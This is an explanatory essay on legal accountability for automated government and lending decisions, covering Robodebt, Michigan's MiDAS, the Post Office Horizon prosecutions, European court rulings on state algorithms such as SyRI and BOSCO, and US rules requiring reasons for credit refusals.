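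The agency later adopted a new rule properly, and Griffen lifted his injunction, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Since January 2019 a different algorithm has assigned people to tiers of need, and the agency then sets the services in an individual plan, according to allegations summarised in *Elder v. Putnam*, a further suit over explanations and appeals. The state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle that suit, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). Under the settlement, recipients who appeal in time keep their existing benefits until the appeal ends, unless they opt out. This may help most recipients more than a better description of the formula would, because they can dispute a cut without first losing the care.

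In Nebraska, Nicholas Bessey has asked a court to stop the state from using its assessment process until it is objective and meets due process, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*.

### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS compared claims for unemployment benefits with wage records and looked for discrepancies. Benefits depend on what a person earned each week, but employers reported wages by the quarter. The program could spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks in that quarter, so a person who lost a job halfway through appeared to have worked and claimed benefits at the same time.

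MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, the program recorded fraud and demanded payment. For about two years, it did this in many cases with no employee involved. The claimant had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a disputed $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state could collect by taking wages and tax refunds.

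The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the program had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 made with some staff involvement, or about 44,000 false accusations in total. The error rate was much lower where staff were involved, but still far too high for findings of fraud. The two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty, so the figures don't measure how many errors the staff caught. A federal suit by the United Auto Workers and several claimants ended in a 2017 settlement that required reviews and limited automatic findings, and the agency refunded about $21 million.

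Refunds did not make up for bankruptcies or lost homes, so claimants also sued for damages. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to give agency officials immunity from the due process claim at that stage of the case. It considered the right to notice and a hearing before such a penalty clearly established, even when the agency used a computer. The plaintiffs also sued companies that helped build or run the system, including SAS, which also produced Houston's teacher scores. But no court appears to have ordered a vendor to compensate a falsely accused claimant.

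Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud, demanded nearly $20,000 and took his tax refunds before it accepted that he had done nothing wrong. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held, four to three, that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their rights under the Michigan constitution and they had no other adequate remedy. The dissenters thought the legislature should decide whether to create such a claim. Three months later, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. It covered roughly 3,000 people, a small share of those accused, partly because Michigan law gives claimants only six months to notify the state that they intend to sue.

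### Robodebt's averages

Australia made the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. From 2015, a scheme later known as Robodebt compared the earnings welfare recipients reported with annual income figures from the tax office. Payments depended on income in each fortnight, but where the department lacked fortnightly figures, its system divided the annual total by the number of fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each.

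Suppose that a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. She correctly reports zero each time. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights:

| Fortnights | Actual earnings in each | Earnings after averaging | Benefit claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | No |
| 14 to 26 | A$0 | A$1,000 | Yes |

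The average gives the correct total for the year but does not match what she earned in any fortnight. The system would record her as having failed to report A$13,000 earned while on benefit. Under a simplified version of such rules, in which the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to owe A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

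Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but staff normally investigated discrepancies and could require employers to supply payslips. Under Robodebt, the department told recipients by letter to explain the discrepancy, sometimes years after the job had ended and the payslips were gone. If they did not answer or could not find the records, the system averaged their income. The department could still require payslips from employers, but it left recipients to find the records without that power.

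The formula was simple and no vendor was keeping it secret, so the department could have told every recipient exactly how it had calculated the debt. But it lacked evidence that a particular person had earned a particular sum in a particular fortnight. A discrepancy with the tax records was a sensible reason to ask questions, but the department could not lawfully treat an average as proof of what someone had earned each fortnight.

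The department had reason to know this early. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation, and from 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside averaged debts for the same reason. The department did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish those decisions, so most other recipients and their lawyers did not hear of them. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it had no proper basis for her debt. The concession avoided a contested judgment but left the government unable to defend the rest of the scheme.

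Justice Murphy of the Federal Court said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and cancelled the debts, and Murphy approved a further A$112 million to settle the class action. He called the scheme a massive failure of public administration but, on the evidence he then had, thought a blunder was more likely than deliberate wrongdoing.

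A royal commission, an inquiry that can compel evidence, obtained much more. Its head, Catherine Holmes, concluded in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had kept it going despite legal warnings, and described the harm to recipients, including suicides.

Two of her 57 recommendations concern automated decisions in general. In the first, she advised the government to consider a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language on their websites when they use automation and how it works, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. In the second, she recommended a body with power to monitor and audit automated systems for technical soundness, fairness and usability. The government accepted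 both recommendations at least in principle and began to consult on a framework in November 2024. Meanwhile, it was preparing a care-funding algorithm that assessors may not override.

Publishing the rules would have exposed Robodebt quickly, since anyone who has worked irregular hours can see what is wrong with averaging income. An audit would probably have been more useful in Idaho, where the problem lay in the records behind the formula. Neither would have been enough without someone willing to act on the findings, because lawyers and tribunal members had already told the department running Robodebt what was wrong.

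The commission's evidence also allowed the victims' lawyers to reopen the class action and argue that senior officials had knowingly acted without legal authority. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs, subject to the Federal Court's approval. That is more than four times the 2021 settlement, and taxpayers fund both. Australia's public service commissioner found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times, but those who had already left the public service could not be dismissed.

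### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The people who ran British post offices had even less chance of checking the computer records used to accuse them. From 1999 the government-owned Post Office required its branches to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. Horizon used a branch's sales and payments to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should have. If it showed that there should be £12,000 in the drawer and there was only £10,000, the branch had a shortfall of £2,000.

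A shortfall can result from theft, a miscounted note or a software error. The contract made subpostmasters, who ran most branches, liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. In practice the Post Office held them liable for any shortfall Horizon showed. They had to accept the accounts to go on trading, and the system gave them no way to record a dispute. Many paid the shortfalls from their savings. Others signed accounts that they knew did not match the cash, and the Post Office itself prosecuted them for false accounting or theft. Between 1999 and 2015 more than 900 people were convicted in cases involving Horizon.

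These cases were much harder to defend because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A 1984 statute had required anyone who relied on a computer record in court to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in 1997 that this had become impractical as computers grew more complex, and Parliament repealed the requirement with effect from 2000. The courts then returned to the older presumption, which they had long applied to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights.

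In theory the prosecution still had to prove its case. If a defendant produced evidence of a relevant fault, the presumption no longer applied, and the prosecution had to show that the computer had been reliable. But Fujitsu held the records of known errors, and the Post Office controlled what the defence received. A subpostmaster's denial that she had taken the money did little to show a fault, because a guilty person would also deny it. She needed documents that she had no right to search for herself and might not know existed.

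Seema Misra was one of the few who tried to challenge Horizon's figures. The Post Office prosecuted her over a shortfall of about £74,000 at her branch in Surrey. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for data about Horizon's faults but obtained only a small part of it. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. Three years later a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had known of bugs and had not told the courts. People who had already been convicted did not see that advice for years.

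The presumption held until 555 claimants pooled their cases and found funding for a civil action. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court had the error records and evidence from two opposing experts. He found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system on which it based the charges. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, a very unusual step.

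By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but by the end of 2025 it had not agreed on a sum. Taxpayers have so far borne almost all of the loss, which began with Fujitsu's software and the Post Office's refusal to doubt it.

Few people want the 1984 rule back as it was. Courts would soon be overwhelmed if they had to hear an expert on every text message and breath test, and a certificate that a computer was working properly proves little if the person who signs it can't see the bugs either. Marshall, Christie, Ladkin and colleagues (2021) propose a middle course in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*. A party that relies on a computer record would first disclose known errors, audits and how it manages faults. If those documents raised a real doubt, that party would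 have to prove that the record could be trusted. The first burden would fall on whoever has the records, and anyone who runs a system well should be able to meet it easily. This would have helped Misra more than a right to an explanation of how Horizon worked, because she lacked a list of the times it had failed.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested focusing on software-generated evidence and excluding ordinary digital material such as photographs and messages. These would be hard to separate, because a phone's software also processes every photograph it takes. At the end of 2025, the presumption was still the law in England and Wales.

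## European courts on algorithms used by the state, 2017 to 2025

In 2017 the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government, ruled that the state must give people who challenge its decisions the means to check a program it used. English courts continued to presume that computers work correctly. The Dutch case concerned six farms near a protected peat bog.

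### The AERIUS nitrogen calculator

Ammonia from livestock drifts through the air and adds nitrogen to nature reserves, which harms plants that need poor soil. By 2015, 118 of the 162 Dutch sites protected under EU nature law were receiving too much nitrogen. Permits for farms, roads and houses had stalled because each project needed a complex and costly study of its effects. The government therefore set up a national programme that forecast how far nitrogen levels would drop, set aside part of that expected drop for emissions from new projects, and assessed the combined effect on nature once for the whole country.

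The law required applicants and permit authorities to use the AERIUS calculator, which worked out how much nitrogen a project would add to each protected site. A project needed no assessment of its own if it added no more than 0.05 or 1 mole of nitrogen (about 0.7 or 14 grams) per hectare a year, depending on the site. For anything larger, the province had to allocate some of the reserved amount.

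In the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a conservation group opposed permits for six farms. One was a new farm with 300 dairy cows, 70 young cattle and 320 pigs, which would add at most 2.99 moles, or about 42 grams, of nitrogen per hectare a year to a nearby bog. The national average was more than 1,500 moles, so nobody could realistically measure so small an addition in the field, and the group had to challenge the calculations instead.

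It questioned the forecast in particular. The programme expected average nitrogen levels to fall from 1,830 moles in 2012 to 1,585 in 2020 even without its own measures. The group replied that calculated emissions had fallen between 2000 and 2012, but the ammonia measured in the air had not fallen since 2000. The Dutch public health institute RIVM, which manages AERIUS, found that the calculator worked correctly. Both could be right, because even with a correct calculator, permits could harm a bog if they depended on a fall in nitrogen that wasn't happening.

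The judges accepted that the compulsory calculator made decisions more efficient and that a six-year programme could not avoid some uncertainty. They were more concerned that, for people who objected to a permit, the decision might come from a "black box". Objectors would then be unable to check how the authority had reached the decision or whether the protected site was safe, which would put them at a disadvantage against the state in court.

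The judges therefore required the ministers behind the programme to publish its choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without being asked. Outsiders had to be able to assess this material, themselves or through an expert, and dispute it with reasons, and a court needed it to review the permits. The duty fell on the ministers rather than the province that issued the permits, which makes sense because the province had to use AERIUS but had not chosen its assumptions.

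Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that Dutch law journals had discussed the nitrogen rulings at length but overlooked this part of them. The Dutch Supreme Court had noticed it and, in August 2018, applied similar reasoning to the computer models that towns use to value homes for tax.

The court decided the farmers' permits under EU nature law, not on the black-box argument. It first asked the ministers for more support for some of their assumptions, as the Raad van State (2018) later recalled, and referred other questions to the EU Court of Justice. In May 2019 the Dutch court held that the programme could not justify any permits, because it counted benefits to nature before they were certain. The ruling stalled thousands of projects, but AERIUS remained in use.

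### Rules that the state must be able to explain

In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council reviewed a new data-protection law that let public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. It considered what the state owes to one person, whereas the Dutch judges wanted critics to be able to check a whole programme.

The Council upheld the law because of its conditions. The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they ask, describe its main features. If it cannot describe them without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. Anyone who appeals within the administration is entitled to a decision that does not rest only on the algorithm. The authority must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person in detail how the algorithm was applied to them. The Council concluded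 that an authority may not base a decision solely on a system that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This is a strong duty to understand, and it includes giving reasons in individual cases. A French authority could not have used a program alone to stop payments to the woman with the score of 44 if the vendor's secrecy prevented it from explaining the score. But the rule applies only where the algorithm decides alone, so an authority may avoid it by having an official approve each result, even if the official approves nearly everything.

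Italy's Council of State considered an algorithm that the education ministry had used to assign thousands of teachers to posts after a 2015 school reform. Some secondary teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces, or to types of school where they had never worked, while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted, and nobody could tell them why.

In April 2019 the Italian judges ruled for the teachers. They thought automation suited a large sorting task that required no discretion, but they treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form, so the ministry had to make it as open to scrutiny as any other rule. The ministry had to disclose who had written the program, how they had developed it, which data it used and how it prioritised them, and to explain all this in terms that a judge could test against the law. The teachers won without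 having to find the bug, because the ministry could not explain the assignments.

In a related case that December, the same court added that a human must be able to check a program's result and, if necessary, reject it. It also dismissed commercial secrecy as an objection, reasoning that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. This is stricter on vendors than the Houston teachers' ruling, which left trade secrets protected, but it gives them an obvious reason to charge more or not to bid.

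SyRI, the Dutch government's welfare-fraud system, combined records such as those on work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing. The government refused to reveal the system's risk model or indicators, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

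The court accepted that the state may use new technology to look for welfare fraud. But it could not verify how the model worked, and the people SyRI flagged were not automatically told. The authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods, and without seeing the model nobody could rule out that it discriminated. The court thought a flag affected people significantly, even though it led only to an investigation. It declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

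### Compulsory screening of air passengers

EU countries must screen air passengers, whereas Dutch authorities could choose whether to use SyRI. A 2016 directive requires EU countries to systematically process large amounts of passenger data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Airlines must send booking records for every flight between the EU and other countries to a national "passenger information unit". The records include names, routes, and contact, payment and baggage details.

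The unit automatically screens all passengers for possible involvement in terrorism or serious crime before they arrive or depart. It may compare their records with databases of wanted people or with "pre-determined criteria", such as travel patterns that police associate with smuggling. If the program finds a match, an employee reviews it and decides whether to pass it to the police or another authority.

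A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. The EU judges called the directive's interference with privacy serious, but upheld it by interpreting it narrowly enough to be compatible with fundamental rights.

The program's record helps explain why they insisted on human review. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people it had flagged were false matches. That rate makes a duty to follow the output indefensible, because the police would have to pursue mostly people who had been wrongly flagged. The screening could still be useful, since a reviewer may be able to dismiss a false match quickly.

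The Court of Justice of the European Union held that units may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. It also held that they may check passengers only against databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert. The criteria must count circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as against them, and must not disadvantage people, even indirectly, because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion. Units must review the criteria regularly to reduce false matches.

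The judges gave two reasons for barring self-learning systems. First, the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which rules out a system that can change its criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. A model that engineers train once, check and then freeze might meet this requirement. Second, the judges warned that AI can be so opaque that nobody can understand why it flagged a passenger, which would make human review pointless and could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. This concern also applies to frozen models, which can be just as opaque. A government that wanted to use one would therefore have a respectable argument based on the directive's wording, but a much weaker one based on its purpose.

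The human review must be substantive. Each country must set clear and objective criteria for the reviewers, and the unit must keep records so that others can check its work. Reviewers must look for discrimination as well as mistakes, and may not pass on a match that gives no reasonable suspicion. The police may not base a decision that significantly harms someone solely on the automated result. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the program's result, the police must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion. The rule for pilots is nearly the opposite, since they must follow a collision warning over a human controller.

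The judges also had to deal with the risk that criminals would learn the criteria. During the administrative stage, the authorities need not reveal the criteria or the programs to the passenger, but they must ensure that the passenger can understand how both work well enough to decide whether to sue. An authority might explain, for example, that the program looks for certain combinations of route, payment and booking time, without saying which ones. If the passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake.

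This answers the problem of gaming better than the Dutch government did for SyRI, because someone outside the administration eventually sees the rules. But it works only if the passenger knows about the match, and a traveller who faces a longer interview at the border may never suspect that a program was involved. In 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court, which had referred the case, annulled parts of the Belgian law.

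### BOSCO and the electricity discount

In Spain, a program determines who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. Under the rules described in the Supreme Court's *Sentencia 1119/2025*, the discount is 35% for "vulnerable" households and 50% for "severely vulnerable" ones. Most applicants qualify by income, with higher limits for circumstances such as disability. Some groups, including large families and certain pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify for the 35% discount whatever their income.

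People apply to an electricity company, which must enter their details into a government program called BOSCO. The program checks the details against official records and reports that the applicant meets the requirements, doesn't meet them, or cannot be checked. It gives no reasons when an applicant doesn't meet them. The company must follow the result and pass it on, and an applicant who disagrees can complain to a consumer office. In 2024, Spain's data protection agency concluded that BOSCO was making the decision, not merely supplying information. The EU Court had reasoned similarly about some credit scores in 2023.

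After applicants complained to Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, it alleged that BOSCO rejected some widows who qualified and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* reports that nearly 1.5 million people received the discount after all existing recipients had to reapply, although an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. That gap presumably includes many people who never applied, so it doesn't measure BOSCO's mistakes.

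Civio asked the ministry for the source code in September 2018. Spain's transparency council declined to order the code's release, and two courts upheld that decision. In 2019 the council did order the release of other documents, and the ministry handed over a functional description of the program and a set of test cases.

A functional description records what the programmers intended the program to do, so it might look perfect even if they misread the rule on widows or typed it in wrongly. The state still had a reasonable argument that nobody needed the code, because the conditions for the discount are in published law and a rejected applicant can show that she meets them without proving that the program malfunctioned. The first court also thought the released documents showed how BOSCO worked and gave no support to the alleged errors.

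The state also argued that copyright protected the code. Civio argued that the code was in effect the regulation that the state applied to each applicant, and Spanish law gives no copyright in regulations or official acts. The Tribunal Supremo rejected this argument and treated BOSCO as a computer program protected like any other, whereas the Italian judges had treated the teachers' algorithm as an administrative rule. The state still lost when the judges weighed the harm from disclosure against the public interest, as the transparency law required. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their investment, and that purpose had little force when the government had written the program itself for a public function and was not selling it. The ministry could also reduce the risk of copying by requiring Civio to sign an undertaking to use the code only for checking.

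The security argument was more serious. Government experts had testified that an attacker who studied the code might find an unknown weakness and use it to reach connected databases. These held tax records and showed who had a disability or had suffered domestic violence. The lower courts had accepted this evidence, and the Supreme Court could not reopen their findings of fact.

The court accepted that disclosing the source code carried a security risk but questioned how much weight that risk deserved. The experts had written that disclosure makes weaknesses more serious in *any* program. If that were enough, the state could refuse to reveal any source code, and the right of access would be meaningless for software. The code contained no personal data, and outside scrutiny might expose weaknesses early enough for the ministry to fix them. The judges pointed out that the government had published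 the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite similar risks. In favor of disclosure, they also considered that the program affected people at risk of energy poverty, gave no reasons for its results, and would repeat any mistake for every similar applicant.

On 11 September 2025, the court ordered the ministry to give Civio BOSCO's source code. Civio published an English translation of the judgment, and its article *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* presents the judgment as requiring transparency from any public algorithm that affects people's rights. This is mostly fair, but the judges wrote more cautiously that transparency "may require, on occasion" the source code. They relied on the state's ownership of BOSCO and the lack of an independent authority to check such programs. A vendor that owned its code would have a stronger copyright claim, and the argument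 about supervision may weaken as regulators begin to enforce the EU's AI Act. The ruling is not binding outside Spain, as FSFE points out. A Dutch court refused to release the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates.

### What the rulings gave the people affected

The courts demanded different kinds of information, and gave it to different people:

| Ruling | What the state had to disclose | Human review | Result |
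|---|---|---|---|
| AERIUS, 2017 | Choices, data and assumptions, to everyone | Not in dispute | More justification required; the programme failed in 2019 on other grounds |
| France, 2018 | Main features on request, and a detailed explanation of the person's own case | On appeal | Law upheld with conditions |
| Italy, 2019 | Authors, development, data and priorities, in terms a judge can test | Someone must be able to reject the result | Teachers won |
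| SyRI, 2020 | Enough about the risk model to verify it | Investigators followed up flags | Legislation lost its force |
| Passenger records, 2022 | How the criteria and programs work; usually the criteria themselves in court | Every match | Directive upheld on a narrow reading |
| BOSCO, 2025 | Source code, to Civio | Not required | Disclosure ordered |

Source code is probably the most useful of these to a group with programmers. Civio could run invented applicants through the code and find an error that affects thousands of widows. A single widow would usually benefit more from being told which condition she had failed according to the program, because she could respond with a pension statement. The French Council came closest to guaranteeing that kind of explanation. Neither the code nor a personal explanation would have helped the conservation group much without the nitrogen forecast.

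None of the six rulings awarded compensation to anyone whom a program had treated wrongly, partly because campaign groups brought four of the cases to stop or examine a system, and the French Council was reviewing a law that had not yet taken effect. A person who can prove harm from unlawful use of their data may claim damages under EU data-protection law, but must bring a separate case. Civio had to pay its own legal costs after seven years of requests and appeals. The judgment in its case did not reopen any rejected application, so a widow whom BOSCO wrongly turned down still has to complain to the consumer office herself.

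## Reasons owed for a credit score, 1974 to 2026

Americans who are refused a bank loan have had a right to specific reasons since the 1970s, whereas BOSCO gives a rejected widow none. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in October 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion, age and some other characteristics, and added the duty to give reasons. Supporters of the duty expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals, and applicants who knew the reasons could correct a mistake or improve their chances next time. A lender that uses a credit score must be able to explain the result, though the Act doesn't require lenders to use one.

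### What an American lender must disclose

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2021), gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender cancels someone's credit, changes the terms of an existing account or offers substantially less than the applicant requested.

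Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give specific principal reasons for its decision. A lender may not simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. If the woman who scored 44 had applied for a loan instead of a disability supplement, a lender would have broken the law by telling her only that she scored 44 and needed 50.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the regulation's official commentary, explains what counts as a reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes both the regulation and the commentary. If a lender rejects an applicant using a scoring system, the reasons it gives must come from the factors the system actually scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one such as "age of automobile" whose connection to repaying a loan may be unclear to the applicant. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons,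 but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough. A lawful notice may therefore consist of four short phrases, which give an applicant much less to dispute than Eldridge's letter gave him.

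A lender that breaks these rules is liable for the applicant's actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and, if she wins, her lawyer's reasonable fees. In a class action, total punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a large bank sent defective notices to 100,000 people, they would receive at most $5 each in punitive damages. The Act doesn't cap damages for actual losses, but an applicant may struggle to prove that a better notice would have saved her money. A safe harbour protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule or interpretation in good faith, even if a court later finds it invalid.

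### Guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concludes that a lender may not use a model that is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. This is an unusually strong duty to understand, because a lender that cannot meet it must give up even an accurate tool.

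A second CFPB circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, the lender would probably break the law by writing "insufficient projected income". If a bank cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the bank might have to name the type of shop or goods.

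According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, both circulars were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, points out that the agency did not criticise any particular interpretation. The agency had adopted a policy of issuing guidance only to reduce the burden on businesses, and it planned to leave most enforcement to others.

The circulars never had the force of law, and the Act, the regulation and the commentary still require specific and accurate reasons. The agency amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns reasons. The most important change removed the regulation's "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. *Trump Administration Sued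 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the amendments in October.

A bank with an unexplainable model is therefore in much the same legal position as in 2022, although the CFPB is less likely to pursue it. The withdrawal doesn't give the bank a safe harbour, since the agency never stated that such models are lawful. An applicant can still sue within five years.

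Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained in November 2026 that the OCC's new framework for bank examiners fails to address the risk that applicants will be refused by AI without clear reasons. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI and independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The audits would probably add more than the guarantee, because the Act already requires reasons, and an applicant who reads "length of residence" has no practical way to check that the model used it.

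From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A customer could then see, for example, that the bank had recorded two years at her address instead of twelve.

### How lenders extract reasons from a score

A lender can find the reasons by comparing the applicant with a reference group. The commentary describes two suitable groups: people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and all applicants. For each factor, the lender subtracts the applicant's points from the group's average, and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

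Suppose that a lender scores four factors and requires 180 points. An applicant gets 160:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 | 90 | 30 |
| Card debt | 40 | 55 | 15 | 58 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 35 | 10 | 37 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 27 | None (8 ahead) | 30 | None (5 ahead) |
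| Total | 160 | 182 | 22 | 215 | 55 |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares her with people who just passed, it will list "card debt" and "length of credit history". If it compares her with all applicants, it will list "payment history" and "card debt". The main reason changes even though her application and the formula stay the same, because in this example people who just passed have often missed payments too. Her payment record is therefore similar to theirs but worse than the average applicant's. A lender that gave three reasons would list the same three factors either way, but in a different order.

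Both letters would be accurate, and the commentary permits both methods, but the applicant might act on them differently. If paying off her cards would earn her the 20 points she lacks, she could qualify fairly soon, whereas a poor payment record can take years to repair. The comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful to her, because it shows how she differs from people who narrowly got a loan. But the lender doesn't have to tell her which comparison it used or how many points she lacked.

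This subtraction works because each factor is scored separately. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor often depends on another. Suppose a model deducts 30 points only from people who have both high card debt and a short credit history. To explain one such person's score, the lender changes her details one at a time to match a reference applicant who has neither problem. If it changes her card debt first, her score rises by 30 points, and changing her credit history then adds nothing. If it changes her credit history first, that change adds all 30 points and changing her card debt adds nothing.

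A popular technique, Shapley values, averages the results over every possible order, which here would assign 15 points to each factor. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't prove either of the other answers wrong. With hundreds of factors, lenders usually have to estimate the average, which can introduce errors. The CFPB warned in its 2022 circular that explanations calculated after the event only approximate a model. It wrote that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

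### When a score is itself a decision

EU law covers automated credit decisions under a general rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the rule is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person has not objected. Another article entitles people who face such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

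Lenders often buy scores from other firms, which makes it harder to decide who owes this information. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a person whom a lender had turned down because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

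If the court had accepted this, the applicant might have had nobody to ask, because SCHUFA knew the formula but would have had no duty to explain it, and a lender with that duty would generally not have known it. The court therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Here, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court left the German judges to decide whether a national exception applied.

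The ruling makes the agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. If one bank rejects everyone below a certain score and another gives the score little weight, the agency has made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but not the second's. An applicant may not know which kind of bank she has dealt with, and the agency may not know either unless it asks. It can also be hard to establish whether a bank employee who looks at the score is genuinely involved in the decision.

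### What a useful explanation contains

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too poor. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked Dun & Bradstreet for an explanation, and an Austrian court ruled that the firm had not given her enough information. The Vienna court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the EU judges what the firm must provide.

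The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand.

The judges suggested that a firm could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the four-factor example, the applicant might learn that she would have passed with 20 more points for card debt. This explanation doesn't require choosing a reference group, and she can act on it more easily than on the words "card debt". But she could also have passed with 10 more points for card debt and 10 more for payment history, so someone still has to choose which change to mention.

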